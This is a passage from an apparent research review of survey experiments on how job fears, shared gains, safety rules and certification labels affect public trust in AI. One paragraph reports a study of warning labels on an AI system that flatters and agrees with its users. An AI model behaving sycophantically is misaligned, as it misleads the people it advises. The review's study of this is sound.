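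Longer severance is the simplest of these measures, and it places the cost on the employer who benefits from the layoff. In Just Capital's first survey wave, at least 65% of the public thought companies should offer people displaced by AI more than they offer in typical layoffs, including longer pay, longer health cover and subsidised retraining. Most executives did not plan to do so. If the law required it, employers might hire fewer people because each would be expensive to dismiss, and severance would not help graduates who were never hired. If all employers paid into a shared fund instead, each hire would add less to an employer's potential severance costs, but layoffs would also become cheaper for the companies that made the most of them.

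Some critics object to all of these measures because mass displacement may never happen. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for failing to pass policies that would help workers today. The argument is most convincing for wage insurance and severance, which cost money only when people lose their jobs. It is less convincing for a large retraining programme, which has to hire teachers before anyone knows what skills the students will need.

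### Which proposals people support

How popular a proposal looks depends a good deal on how the survey asks about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund. When the polling firm Verasight gave 1,000 adults seven ideas and let them tick any that they would ask policymakers to adopt, no idea got much more than half that level of support (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). In a Harris Poll survey commissioned by the Milken Institute, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to start preparing workers (Fortune, May 2026).

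| Proposal | What respondents were judging | In favour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training for employees | Whether it is critical for companies to provide it | 90% | Just Capital |
| Preparing workers for AI | Whether they want the government to start | 80% | Fortune |
| Half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | Whether they support it | 69% | Stanciuc |
| Extra help for workers displaced by AI | Whether companies should give more than in a typical layoff | At least 65% | Just Capital |
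| Tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all | Which of seven ideas they would ask for | 40% | Verasight |
| Free retraining | Which of seven ideas they would ask for | 37% | Verasight |
| Easier unemployment benefits | Which of seven ideas they would ask for | 36% | Verasight |

The 40% who ticked the dividend in Verasight's survey may understate support for it, because people can like an idea without ticking its box. Respondents probably tick the policies they care about, and a question about a single policy would show whether they tolerate it. The tax and dividend led retraining by less than the margin of error, which was about three points. Only 9% would ask policymakers to do nothing.

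The largest test of these ideas is *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) by CSAIP, an American group that develops policies for spreading the gains from AI. CSAIP tested 79 economic policies with Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that usually works for Democrats. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option.

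The arguments matter because a new idea can sound attractive until people hear its drawbacks. CSAIP reports net support, which is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Because respondents had to choose a side, net support of 40 points means 70% were for and 30% against. Twelve policies had net support of at least 40 points, 48 had at least 15, and 61 had more supporters than opponents. Some of these supporters had no real opinion, and one sentence of criticism is much milder than an industry-funded campaign.

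Policies on jobs and training had the most support. People strongly supported retraining and compensation for workers affected by automation, and liked using progressive taxes to pay for training, apprenticeships and care work. Taxes as a category had less support, as did income support and public ownership or governance of companies. CSAIP says that the tax and ownership proposals were also the least familiar. People may be more willing to support a tax when they know what it will fund.

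Eighteen of the 79 policies did not have more supporters than opponents, and nearly all of them seem to have mentioned AI. CSAIP reports that 31 of the 48 policies that directly mention AI had majority support. If it counted majorities the same way throughout, 30 of the other 31 policies must have had majority support too. This suggests that a government could win more support for protecting workers by expanding familiar programmes than by creating a new one for AI. It does not prove that the word "AI" puts people off, because CSAIP included the other policies as a baseline, and many were probably familiar ideas that Americans had liked for years.

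Blue Rose Research (2026) concluded in January that voters did not want the government to "run the industry or hand out checks". Ownership and income support were less popular in CSAIP's survey, which fits that conclusion, but the 69% support for a stock transfer and the dividend's first place in Verasight's list do not. Perhaps people like receiving a share of AI companies' wealth more than they like the government controlling it. A minister planning such a fund should expect support to fall once opponents describe it as state control. CSAIP warns that popular policies are not necessarily effective.

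*AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, which analyses an OECD survey, found that people across educational groups worried about AI automation. It also found that those who worried were more likely to support less familiar remedies such as a basic income or a robot tax.

### Whether people who expect to lose also doubt that AI is safe

Mayer and colleagues' theory implies that unequal gains make people suspicious of safety claims. If so, people who expect to lose from AI should also be more likely to think it dangerous. Surveys that ask the same people about both could test this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. Of those with jobs, 41% feared losing their job or some of their hours, and 65% of the whole sample said the government had done too little to regulate AI. These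 percentages don't show how many workers held both views. If workers wanted more regulation at the same rate as the whole sample, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 41%. Wanting regulation is also not quite the same as doubting safety, since a worker might want rules to protect her job.

South Korea gives reason to doubt that fears about AI's safety and its economic effects always go together. In Pew's survey, it tied for first in expecting job losses and ranked first in expecting more inequality, but it was not among the countries most concerned about AI in daily life, which were Australia, the United States, Brazil and Canada. A pattern among countries may not hold among individuals, and general concern covers more than safety, but South Koreans can evidently expect AI to increase inequality without being especially uneasy about it.

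Even a strong correlation among individuals would not show which belief came first. A worker who expects to lose her job might start to doubt the company's safety claims. Another might hear about a dangerous failure and conclude that such a careless company would not look after its workers either. Something else, such as party loyalty, could also produce both beliefs.

Suppose a town has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. Among the Democrats, 70% fear for their jobs and 70% think AI unsafe, but neither belief affects the other, so 49 people hold both. Among the Republicans, both figures are 30%, and 9 people hold both. Across the town, 58 of the 100 people who fear for their jobs think AI unsafe, compared with 42 of the 100 who do not. A pollster who ignored party would find a 16-point gap and might conclude that economic fear causes safety fear, although the two are unrelated within each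 party.

American opinion gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in late 2024 were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. A change in the safety of AI is unlikely to have moved the parties in opposite directions. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause, and it could also have altered views of who gains from AI.

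Pollsters can adjust for party, age and income, but not for causes they didn't measure. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help more. If people usually began to fear losing their jobs months before they began to doubt AI's safety, that would support the economic explanation. But people may simply notice layoffs sooner than safety problems, and a single news story can change both beliefs between interviews.

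In the forum discussion *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* (2026), Michael Dickens guesses that people would still hate AI even if a public fund made them money from it. Dickens suggests checking whether Americans with retirement accounts, which almost always include some AI shares, like AI more than those without. Dickens acknowledges that people with these accounts also tend to be richer and have steadier jobs, so a difference between the groups might have nothing to do with the shares.

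## Experiments on jobs, shared gains and trust

Survey experiments can test whether bad economic news makes people distrust AI, but few measure trust in AI itself. Most measure related attitudes, such as trust in democracy, or whether people think a company's decision is fair or new rules are needed.

### Jobs and trust in democracy

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) began *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for their politics, background and attitudes to technology.

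To test whether the belief causes the dissatisfaction, the researchers ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human workers, and others read about one in which it creates new jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. An experiment with 400 Americans, reported in an earlier version of the paper, found the same pattern, so the direction of the effect seems reliable.

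The effect could still be small, because with roughly 600 people reading each text, a difference of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) would be statistically significant. The experiment also compared a gloomy text with a hopeful one, so the gloomy text may have lowered trust, the hopeful one may have raised it, or both. Because the texts described the future, some participants may have been saying how they would feel if it came about.

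Trust differed between the two groups in the experiments, even though nobody lost a job and both groups lived with the same AI and the same democracy. Granulo told the University of Vienna that "targeted communication" could change people's beliefs by stressing that democratic choices can still shape AI's effect on work. This would be good advice if governments then made those choices. But the same message might also raise trust in a government that planned to do nothing, which is Cofone's worry about Canada.

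The researchers did not test why the text about replacement lowered trust. People may blame the government for failing to protect workers, or they may conclude that ordinary voters have no influence over technology. Better unemployment insurance would address the first concern, but addressing the second would require giving people a say in decisions about technology. Readers of the text also became less willing to take part in politics, which fits the second explanation slightly better, since voters who were angry but expected the government to listen would have a reason to get involved.

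### Political messages and how long they work

Reading one short text is a poor substitute for living through a wave of layoffs, and its effect may fade quickly. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recontacted some of their participants to see whether the effect lasted.

A survey experiment in October and early November 2024 included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read no statement, and the rest read one of three by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they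 read it more carefully than most voters read a speech.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each statement changed answers relative to this group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
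|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most, but it combined a forecast of job losses with a politician's promise to protect workers, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Battiston and colleagues describe the results as similar across countries, but the rise was about 11 points in Italy, 6 in the United States and less than 3 in Germany, where it could be due to chance.

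Support for political action did not always match support for particular policies. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, even the statement that AI would be good for the economy. Perhaps reading about AI at all made people think about those who might lose out. The statements did not make people more worried about losing their own jobs, so any concern they aroused was about society in general.

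Battiston and colleagues concluded from the fall in willingness to sign petitions that making AI a political issue discourages people from acting on it. This conclusion is based on the effects of the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closer to what a union leader would say, had no clear effect. The fall was also concentrated in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 5 points. The estimates for Germany and Italy are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% went on to do so on the petition website.

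About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in policy views between those who had read different statements. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed one half as large. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys and may have masked any remaining effect.

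The fall in trust that Granulo and colleagues found may be equally brief. But economic beliefs could still reduce trust for longer, because people who fear for their jobs hear about AI more than once between October and January. If headlines renew the effect every week, it could last as long as the headlines continue.

### Layoffs, profits and strict rules

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries. Demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when firms created new jobs alongside the losses. If people mainly resented companies for keeping the gains, demand should have been higher when layoffs raised profits than when they did not.

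People seem to have weighed the total benefit against the harm. A layoff that raises profits seems less wasteful than one that benefits nobody, and some respondents may have expected the company to invest the money or hire again later. This resembles Coleman's bet more than Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory, in which a company that profits at its workers' expense should seem less fair and so less trustworthy. However, respondents were judging how strict the rules should be, and someone may think a profitable company deserves lighter rules without believing what it says about safety.

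People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right. Sacchi and Buzzelli see this as an opportunity for parties of the left. It is also a reason to doubt that party loyalty explains everything, since answers varied with the consequences for jobs, either among the same people or, if each person judged only one situation, among similar people.

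The survey is older than the article. Sacchi and Buzzelli date it both to spring 2024 and to "between 2024 and 2025", and both dates could be right. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion*, researchers were due to present preliminary results from a ten-country version in late May 2024, so most interviews had probably taken place by then, and the eleventh country may have been added later. Either way, the answers predate the arguments of September 2026 over slowing AI development.

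Majorities in all 11 countries also supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

### Whether shared gains make automation seem fairer

Sharing the gains might make a company more trusted if it makes the company's decisions seem fairer, since fairness is part of what Mayer and colleagues call integrity. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on perceived fairness in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*. In March 2022 they surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a manufacturer that introduces a new "computer-based productivity-improving technology".

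A sixth of participants read a news article about the downsides, in which an employee of 20 years said that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read that production costs would fall, prices might fall too, and some jobs would be lost and others created. The remaining two thirds saw four tables with exact, randomly varied figures for prices, jobs and pay. Everyone then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the company's decision was fair.

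| What participants learned | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Costs only | 3.23 |
| Costs and benefits, in general terms | 3.68 |
| Costs and benefits, with figures | 3.37 |

Learning of the benefits made the decision seem fairer, but the comparison overstates the effect of the benefits themselves. The employee in the news article called the change "devastating", while the general description mentioned neither an employee nor the number of job losses. Some of the 0.45-point difference between the two may come from removing the bad news and the emotion rather than from adding the good news.

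People were less approving when they saw exact figures than when they read a vague description of the gains and losses. Magistro and colleagues suggest that those who read the vague description imagined a better trade-off than the tables showed. In the average table, prices fell by about 21%, and the company gained 67 high-skilled workers and lost 100 low-skilled ones. Average high-skilled pay rose from $100,000 to $138,000, while low-skilled pay fell from $30,000 to $22,500.

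By these figures, the company's total wage bill would rise by half, from $26 million to about $39 million, but the low-skilled workers' share of it would fall from 23% to 6%. A promise that "workers" will share the gains from AI doesn't specify which workers. A minister could truthfully announce that automation had raised workers' pay at this company, though most of its factory workers would find the announcement insulting.

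Because the figures varied at random, Magistro and colleagues could tell which ones mattered most. Price had by far the largest effect. The average rating was 3.52 when the price of the product halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. People also thought the decision fairer when the company cut fewer jobs or created more. Pay cuts made it seem less fair, but pay rises had no clear effect, so paying some workers more may not make up for paying others less.

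People who do not work for the company also share in the gains when its products get cheaper, and participants may have thought of themselves as customers rather than as factory workers. In real life, customers would have to notice the gain. They would notice a car that costs $12,500 instead of $25,000, but few could say how much of a 2% price cut was due to AI.

None of this changed what people wanted from the government. The three groups gave about the same support to retraining, a basic income, a tax on automation and five other policies, with retraining the most popular. In surveys, however, people's beliefs about AI are correlated with their policy views. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that 37.5% of respondents see AI as bad for workers and consumers and good only for firms, and this group favours taxing and regulating it. Another 33.5% think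 AI complements workers' skills, and they prefer to help workers adapt. Magistro and colleagues' result suggests that these policy views do not simply follow from the latest information about costs and benefits. They may come from a political outlook people already held, which also shapes what they believe about AI.

The experiment barely dealt with AI. Only the introduction to the tables mentioned AI specialists, and the fieldwork took place before ChatGPT was released. People may judge a chatbot that replaces accountants differently from a machine that replaces assembly workers, though both raise the same question of who gains.

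### Jobs and ethics in the same experiment

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) varied both economic promises and good conduct, which makes it easier to learn whether the two interact than in an experiment that varies only one. The experiment ran in 2019 with 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India. Each participant saw five pairs of invented algorithms and chose which one in each pair the authorities should prohibit.

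Seven features varied at random, including the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent, the creation of new jobs, the treatment of private data and discrimination. The table shows, in percentage points, how much some of these features changed the chance that people would choose to prohibit an algorithm.

| Feature | Germany | Britain | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
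| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| New jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

India's unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk. The effects of data collection in Chile and of discrimination in China and India are too small to distinguish from zero. Job losses and job creation mattered in every country, while the ethical features mattered much more in some countries than in others. People therefore cared about economic consequences even when they also knew how the algorithm treated data and minorities, so their economic worries did not simply reflect ethical ones.

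Ehret then predicted how people would treat eight complete algorithms. The ethical version let users control their data, treated groups equally, made no choices between people and money, and was easy to understand. The unethical version was the opposite in all four respects. Ehret combined each version with four economic outcomes, ranging from a high risk of unemployment and no new jobs to a low risk and new jobs.

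Germans would be less likely than average to prohibit the ethical algorithm even if it threatened jobs and created none, and Britons would be about as likely as average to do so. Germans would be more likely than average to prohibit the unethical algorithm even if it brought new jobs and little risk of unemployment. The same holds, less certainly, for Britons. Ehret concludes that ethical harms vastly outweigh economic benefits.

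That conclusion is too strong. The unethical algorithm combines four bad features and the economic outcomes only two, so the comparison favours ethics. Which features matter more also depends on the country. In Germany, the differences in the table for data collection and discrimination add up to 39 points, compared with 28 for the two economic features. In India, the totals are 10 and 14.

The eight predictions also cannot show whether ethics and economics interact, because Ehret calculated them from a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. By assumption, new jobs add the same amount whether the algorithm is ethical or unethical. In reality, people might welcome new jobs from an algorithm they approve of but reject one that spies on them even if it creates jobs.

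Suppose new jobs lower the chance of prohibition by 13 points on average and bad ethics raise it by 33. The invented figures below show two publics that fit these averages.

| Algorithm | Chance of prohibition if the effects simply add up | Chance of prohibition if ethics changes the value of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical, no new jobs | 40% | 45% |
| Ethical, new jobs | 27% | 22% |
| Unethical, no new jobs | 73% | 68% |
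| Unethical, new jobs | 60% | 65% |

In the first public, new jobs lower the chance by 13 points whether or not the algorithm is ethical. In the second, they lower it by 23 points if the algorithm is ethical and by only 3 if it is not. The average effect is the same in both publics, but a government should treat them differently. It could make up for weak safeguards in the first by creating enough jobs, but in the second it would have to fix the safeguards before new jobs won it much support.

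Ehret has published the data, so other researchers could look for an interaction directly. They might miss a small one, because measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes about four times as many people, and only a fraction of the 932 came from each country.

Even a positive result would not test Mayer and colleagues' theory, which concerns whether people believe a company's claims. Ehret told participants as fact, in a table, that an algorithm was fair or that it discriminated, so they had nothing to doubt.

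### How managers respond to news about job losses

In many businesses, managers decide whether AI is used in practice, whatever their executives announce. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2025 experiment with about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervise at least one employee. Each watched a roughly two-minute video presenting research on how AI raises productivity, research on how it may displace workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

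More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, about three quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers.

The video about displacement cut managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to argue for it at work by 0.44. About two thirds of the managers who watched it were less keen on AI than the average manager who watched the neutral video. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

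Bad news thus had far more effect than good news, as Slovic's theory predicts. But most of these managers already believed that AI raises productivity, so they learned little from the good news. Managers with less experience of AI did respond to the good news, which suggests that novelty explains at least part of the difference.

After watching the displacement video, managers planned for less AI and fewer staff, whereas a manager who thought only about costs should have planned for more AI and fewer staff. Their staffing intentions fell by 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because of the American managers. They may have wanted to protect their teams, or uncertainty may have made them put off decisions of every kind. The managers who had been planning to hire the most cut back their plans for AI the most, which fits either explanation.

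The experiment also gives some of the best evidence that economic news changes what people think of AI itself. After the video about displacement, managers rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher. To estimate how much of the fall in adoption plans these two changes could explain, Merritt and colleagues compared the video's effect before and after adjusting for managers' views of benefits and risks. Lower perceived benefits accounted for about 40% of the fall and higher perceived risks for about 30%, leaving about 30% unexplained. The two beliefs explained little of the fall in staffing plans.

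The lower rating of benefits is the more surprising result, because a video about AI taking over people's tasks implies, if anything, that AI is good at them. Slovic's affect heuristic could explain it, if the video made managers feel worse about AI. The higher rating of risks is harder to interpret. A manager who has just watched a video about lost jobs may mean only that AI is risky for jobs, without thinking any less of its accuracy or security.

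The percentages also rest on the assumption that beliefs about AI shape plans to use it. The researchers randomized which videos people saw but not what they believed, and a manager who had just turned against AI might have rated its benefits lower to justify herself. The plans are also only intentions, which she might abandon if her chief executive pressed her to meet targets.

Still, the result complicates Canada's plan to raise adoption by building trust. If managers hold back because they fear for their staff, a certificate that a product is safe will not reassure them, because they would want to know what happens to the people whose work it does.

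### What economic beliefs change

The experiments provide more evidence that economic beliefs change people's trust than that they change what people want from the government. Battiston and colleagues shifted policy demands by a few points, but the effect was undetectable two months later. Magistro and colleagues did not shift them at all. The results of Sacchi and Buzzelli and of Ehret show that people want different rules for AI that destroys jobs than for AI that creates them. But those people were judging different situations, so the results don't show that people change their minds about policy when they learn more about the economy.

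Policy demands are also an unreliable sign of what people think of AI, because people who want more redistribution don't necessarily distrust the technology. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave 1,041 British adults three work tasks and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. Those encouraged to use it had more positive views of AI and no greater fear for their jobs, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policies. They apparently expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who would not.

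Granulo and colleagues provide direct evidence that beliefs about jobs affect trust in institutions, at least for the duration of a questionnaire. Their evidence concerns democracy in general, though. A voter may lose some faith in democracy and still trust the regulator that approves medical software, and AI companies might lose much more trust than the political system does.

The evidence on trust in AI itself comes mainly from Merritt and colleagues' study of managers, who became less willing to use AI after two minutes of bad news about jobs. Willingness to use AI is close to trust, if trust means being willing to rely on a system, but the managers were deciding on behalf of other people. A patient whose doctor uses AI to read a scan faces a different decision, and she may not care how the software affects jobs in radiology.

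Most of the evidence is also about losing jobs, while governments promise a share of the gains. Even if a threat to jobs lowers trust, a promised dividend would not necessarily raise it. The best evidence that it might is Magistro and colleagues' finding that lower prices make automation seem fairer, but they asked people whether the company's decision was fair, not whether they would rely on the technology.

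## Experiments on safety rules, assurance and experience of AI

Governments also hope to win trust by making AI safe, or by certifying that it is. People clearly want safety rules, but the rules would not necessarily make them trust AI more. Anything that does raise trust might also raise trust in unreliable systems.

### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report the largest recent experiment on what people want from AI rules, a conjoint study they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each participant compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and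 whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

Participants chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, participants must have chosen the safety proposal about six times in ten.

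| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| Britain | Safety | Government | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
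| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg call the Indian preference for safety modest in their main text but not statistically significant in their supplement. Participants with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job favoured safety about 8.5 points less strongly than participants with none of these. Ministers and their advisers mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

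Some participants may have chosen safety because they think that is what regulation is for. Someone who values innovation could reasonably expect companies to innovate without being required to.

The advantage of safety proposals was only one or two points larger when government authorities developed the rules than when technology firms did. This counts somewhat against Mayer and colleagues' theory, because people who doubted companies' motives should have valued safety rules less when firms developed them. However, participants may have assumed that a rule described as strengthening safety would do so whoever wrote it.

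People who expected AI at work to affect them badly preferred safety rules for the workplace more strongly than people who expected it to help them. The experiment did not vary these expectations, so this is only a correlation. Some participants may also have counted losing a job as one of the "AI harms" that the safety proposals were meant to prevent.

In a separate question, participants agreed on average that AI requires regulation (5.3 on a seven-point scale). Their answers did not differ significantly with how much they trusted technology firms. Bullock and colleagues found less support for restrictions among Americans who trusted AI companies, but the two findings are compatible because agreeing that AI needs regulation is much easier than agreeing to slow its development or ban some systems.

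These are preferences about rules. To learn whether safeguards increase trust, researchers have to show people a product with and without them.

### Seals, certificates and graded labels

Canada plans a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI products, but an experiment in Germany suggests such certificates may do little to increase trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. Some were offered an AI adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. Others read that TÜV, a German agency known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. The rest were offered a certified human adviser.

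Such a proof is called formal verification. It covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. It could prove, for example, that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,700 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 | €50,000 |
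| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,700 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust and money between the three versions of FinBot were small enough to be due to chance. The proof did make people feel they understood FinBot better, although they had read about how someone checked it, not how it picks investments.

Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. These results changed trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. But a single result can mislead people. The researchers attributed the gains and losses partly to the market, and an adviser proven to respect its client's wishes can still lose money in a bad market.

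The certificate may have failed partly because participants were told that it did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. Few companies would include that caveat with a certification logo. Participants also did not risk real money, and a sample of this size could have missed a small effect.

Other experiments on seals have produced conflicting results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, but that people trusted a system more if they trusted the institution that issued its seal. In a Swiss survey of 302 people, however, labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis or loan approval.

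*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses one possible explanation, that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do less for systems at either extreme. This does not explain the FinBot result well, because trust in the version without assurance was close to the middle of the scale. The issuer's reputation is a more promising explanation, although TÜV is well known in Germany and its name did not help FinBot. If a seal's effect depends on the issuer's reputation, a government certificate would mainly reassure people who already trust the government.

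A label with several grades may work better than a simple seal. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Higher grades raised people's trust, their intention to use a product and the amount they thought it was worth. Because the products were fictional, the experiment shows that people can read such a label but does not test whether real grades would be accurate.

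Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade, which would be a problem for a voluntary scheme. Suppose three products deserve scores of 20, 50 and 80, and buyers give any unlabelled product 50. Only the maker of the best product gains from applying for a label, and buyers continue to trust the worst product 30 points too much. Buyers might become warier as labels spread, since in another set of experiments people who had seen labelled AI systems trusted unlabelled ones less. A compulsory label would not depend on buyers learning to be wary of unlabelled products.

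Labels also depend on honest testing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves, but warns that the industry could capture the bodies that certify its products. It recommends independent oversight of certifiers and regular checks that they reach consistent results.

None of these experiments randomly varied whether a law covered the product or whether its maker had made a safety pledge. The case that laws would raise trust still rests largely on people's predictions about their own trust, as in the British survey that Parker reports. Such predictions may be wrong. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study wanted formal verification more than any other assurance, yet it did not raise trust in FinBot.

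### Cues that raise trust in wrong answers

Assurance helps people match their trust in AI to its reliability only if they respond differently to good and bad evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants rated how much they trusted Google's AI-generated answers to questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines.

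Adding references raised trust just as much when the links were broken and the sources made up as when the references were valid. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this did not make them trust answers with invalid references any less. References significantly raised trust on three of the nine questions, about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not on those about vaccines or health care.

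Some participants saw answers with coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in particular passages. They trusted these answers less than plain ones, even when the highlighting marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones.

Participants also trusted an answer more when they read that 65–95% of users had found it helpful than when they read that 5–35% had, although Li and Aral had picked the percentages at random. Google's explanation of how AI search works had no effect on trust on average, but raised it among people who had never used generative AI.

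A company that cared only about being trusted could therefore add references, hide its system's uncertainty and display flattering ratings without making its answers more accurate. A worthless certificate might raise trust in the same way as a made-up reference. The law can help by punishing false claims, since buyers may not be able to recognise them.

People who trusted the AI answers more also spent less time evaluating them, which fits Bashir and colleagues' definition of trust as checking less often. If an invalid reference raises trust, it may also make people less likely to discover the mistake. In this experiment, however, references increased the time people spent evaluating answers.

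Warnings can lower trust in AI without much changing what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tends to flatter its users and agree with them, in an experiment with 2,610 people. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy or its effects lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people. A survey that measured only trust would therefore overstate how cautious the labels had made them.

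A basic notice that the system was AI made no detectable difference, so a chatbot company could comply with the EU's disclosure rule without making its users any more careful.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports a smaller experiment, in which 100 people rated answers to medical questions. They trusted accurate AI answers more when these were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as AI's, but the doctor label had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers. Perhaps people noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate answers. However, an experiment with 100 people can easily miss an effect, and the study as a whole found that people judged AI's medical answers to be as valid as doctors', despite the AI answers' low accuracy.

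### How the mention of AI changes trust

Li and Aral also showed some participants the same information as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it, although this result weakened in one of the statistical checks. Since the information was identical, any difference must come from what people think of AI, not from the quality of the answer.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) found much larger differences in an experiment with 1,491 American adults in spring 2024. Half read short texts about advances in AI, and half read about other scientific advances in the same three fields. Both groups then rated their trust in each advance. The last column of the table shows how much lower trust was in the AI group, in standard deviations.

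| Field | AI text | Science text | Gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What the models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Dating | Relationships with chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 |

The two groups read about different advances, so the experiment does not show how much less people trust an advance when they credit it to AI. Someone can believe a finding about brain chemistry and still not want a chatbot as a partner. The gap was smallest for the medical texts, which are the closest match because both concern cancer.

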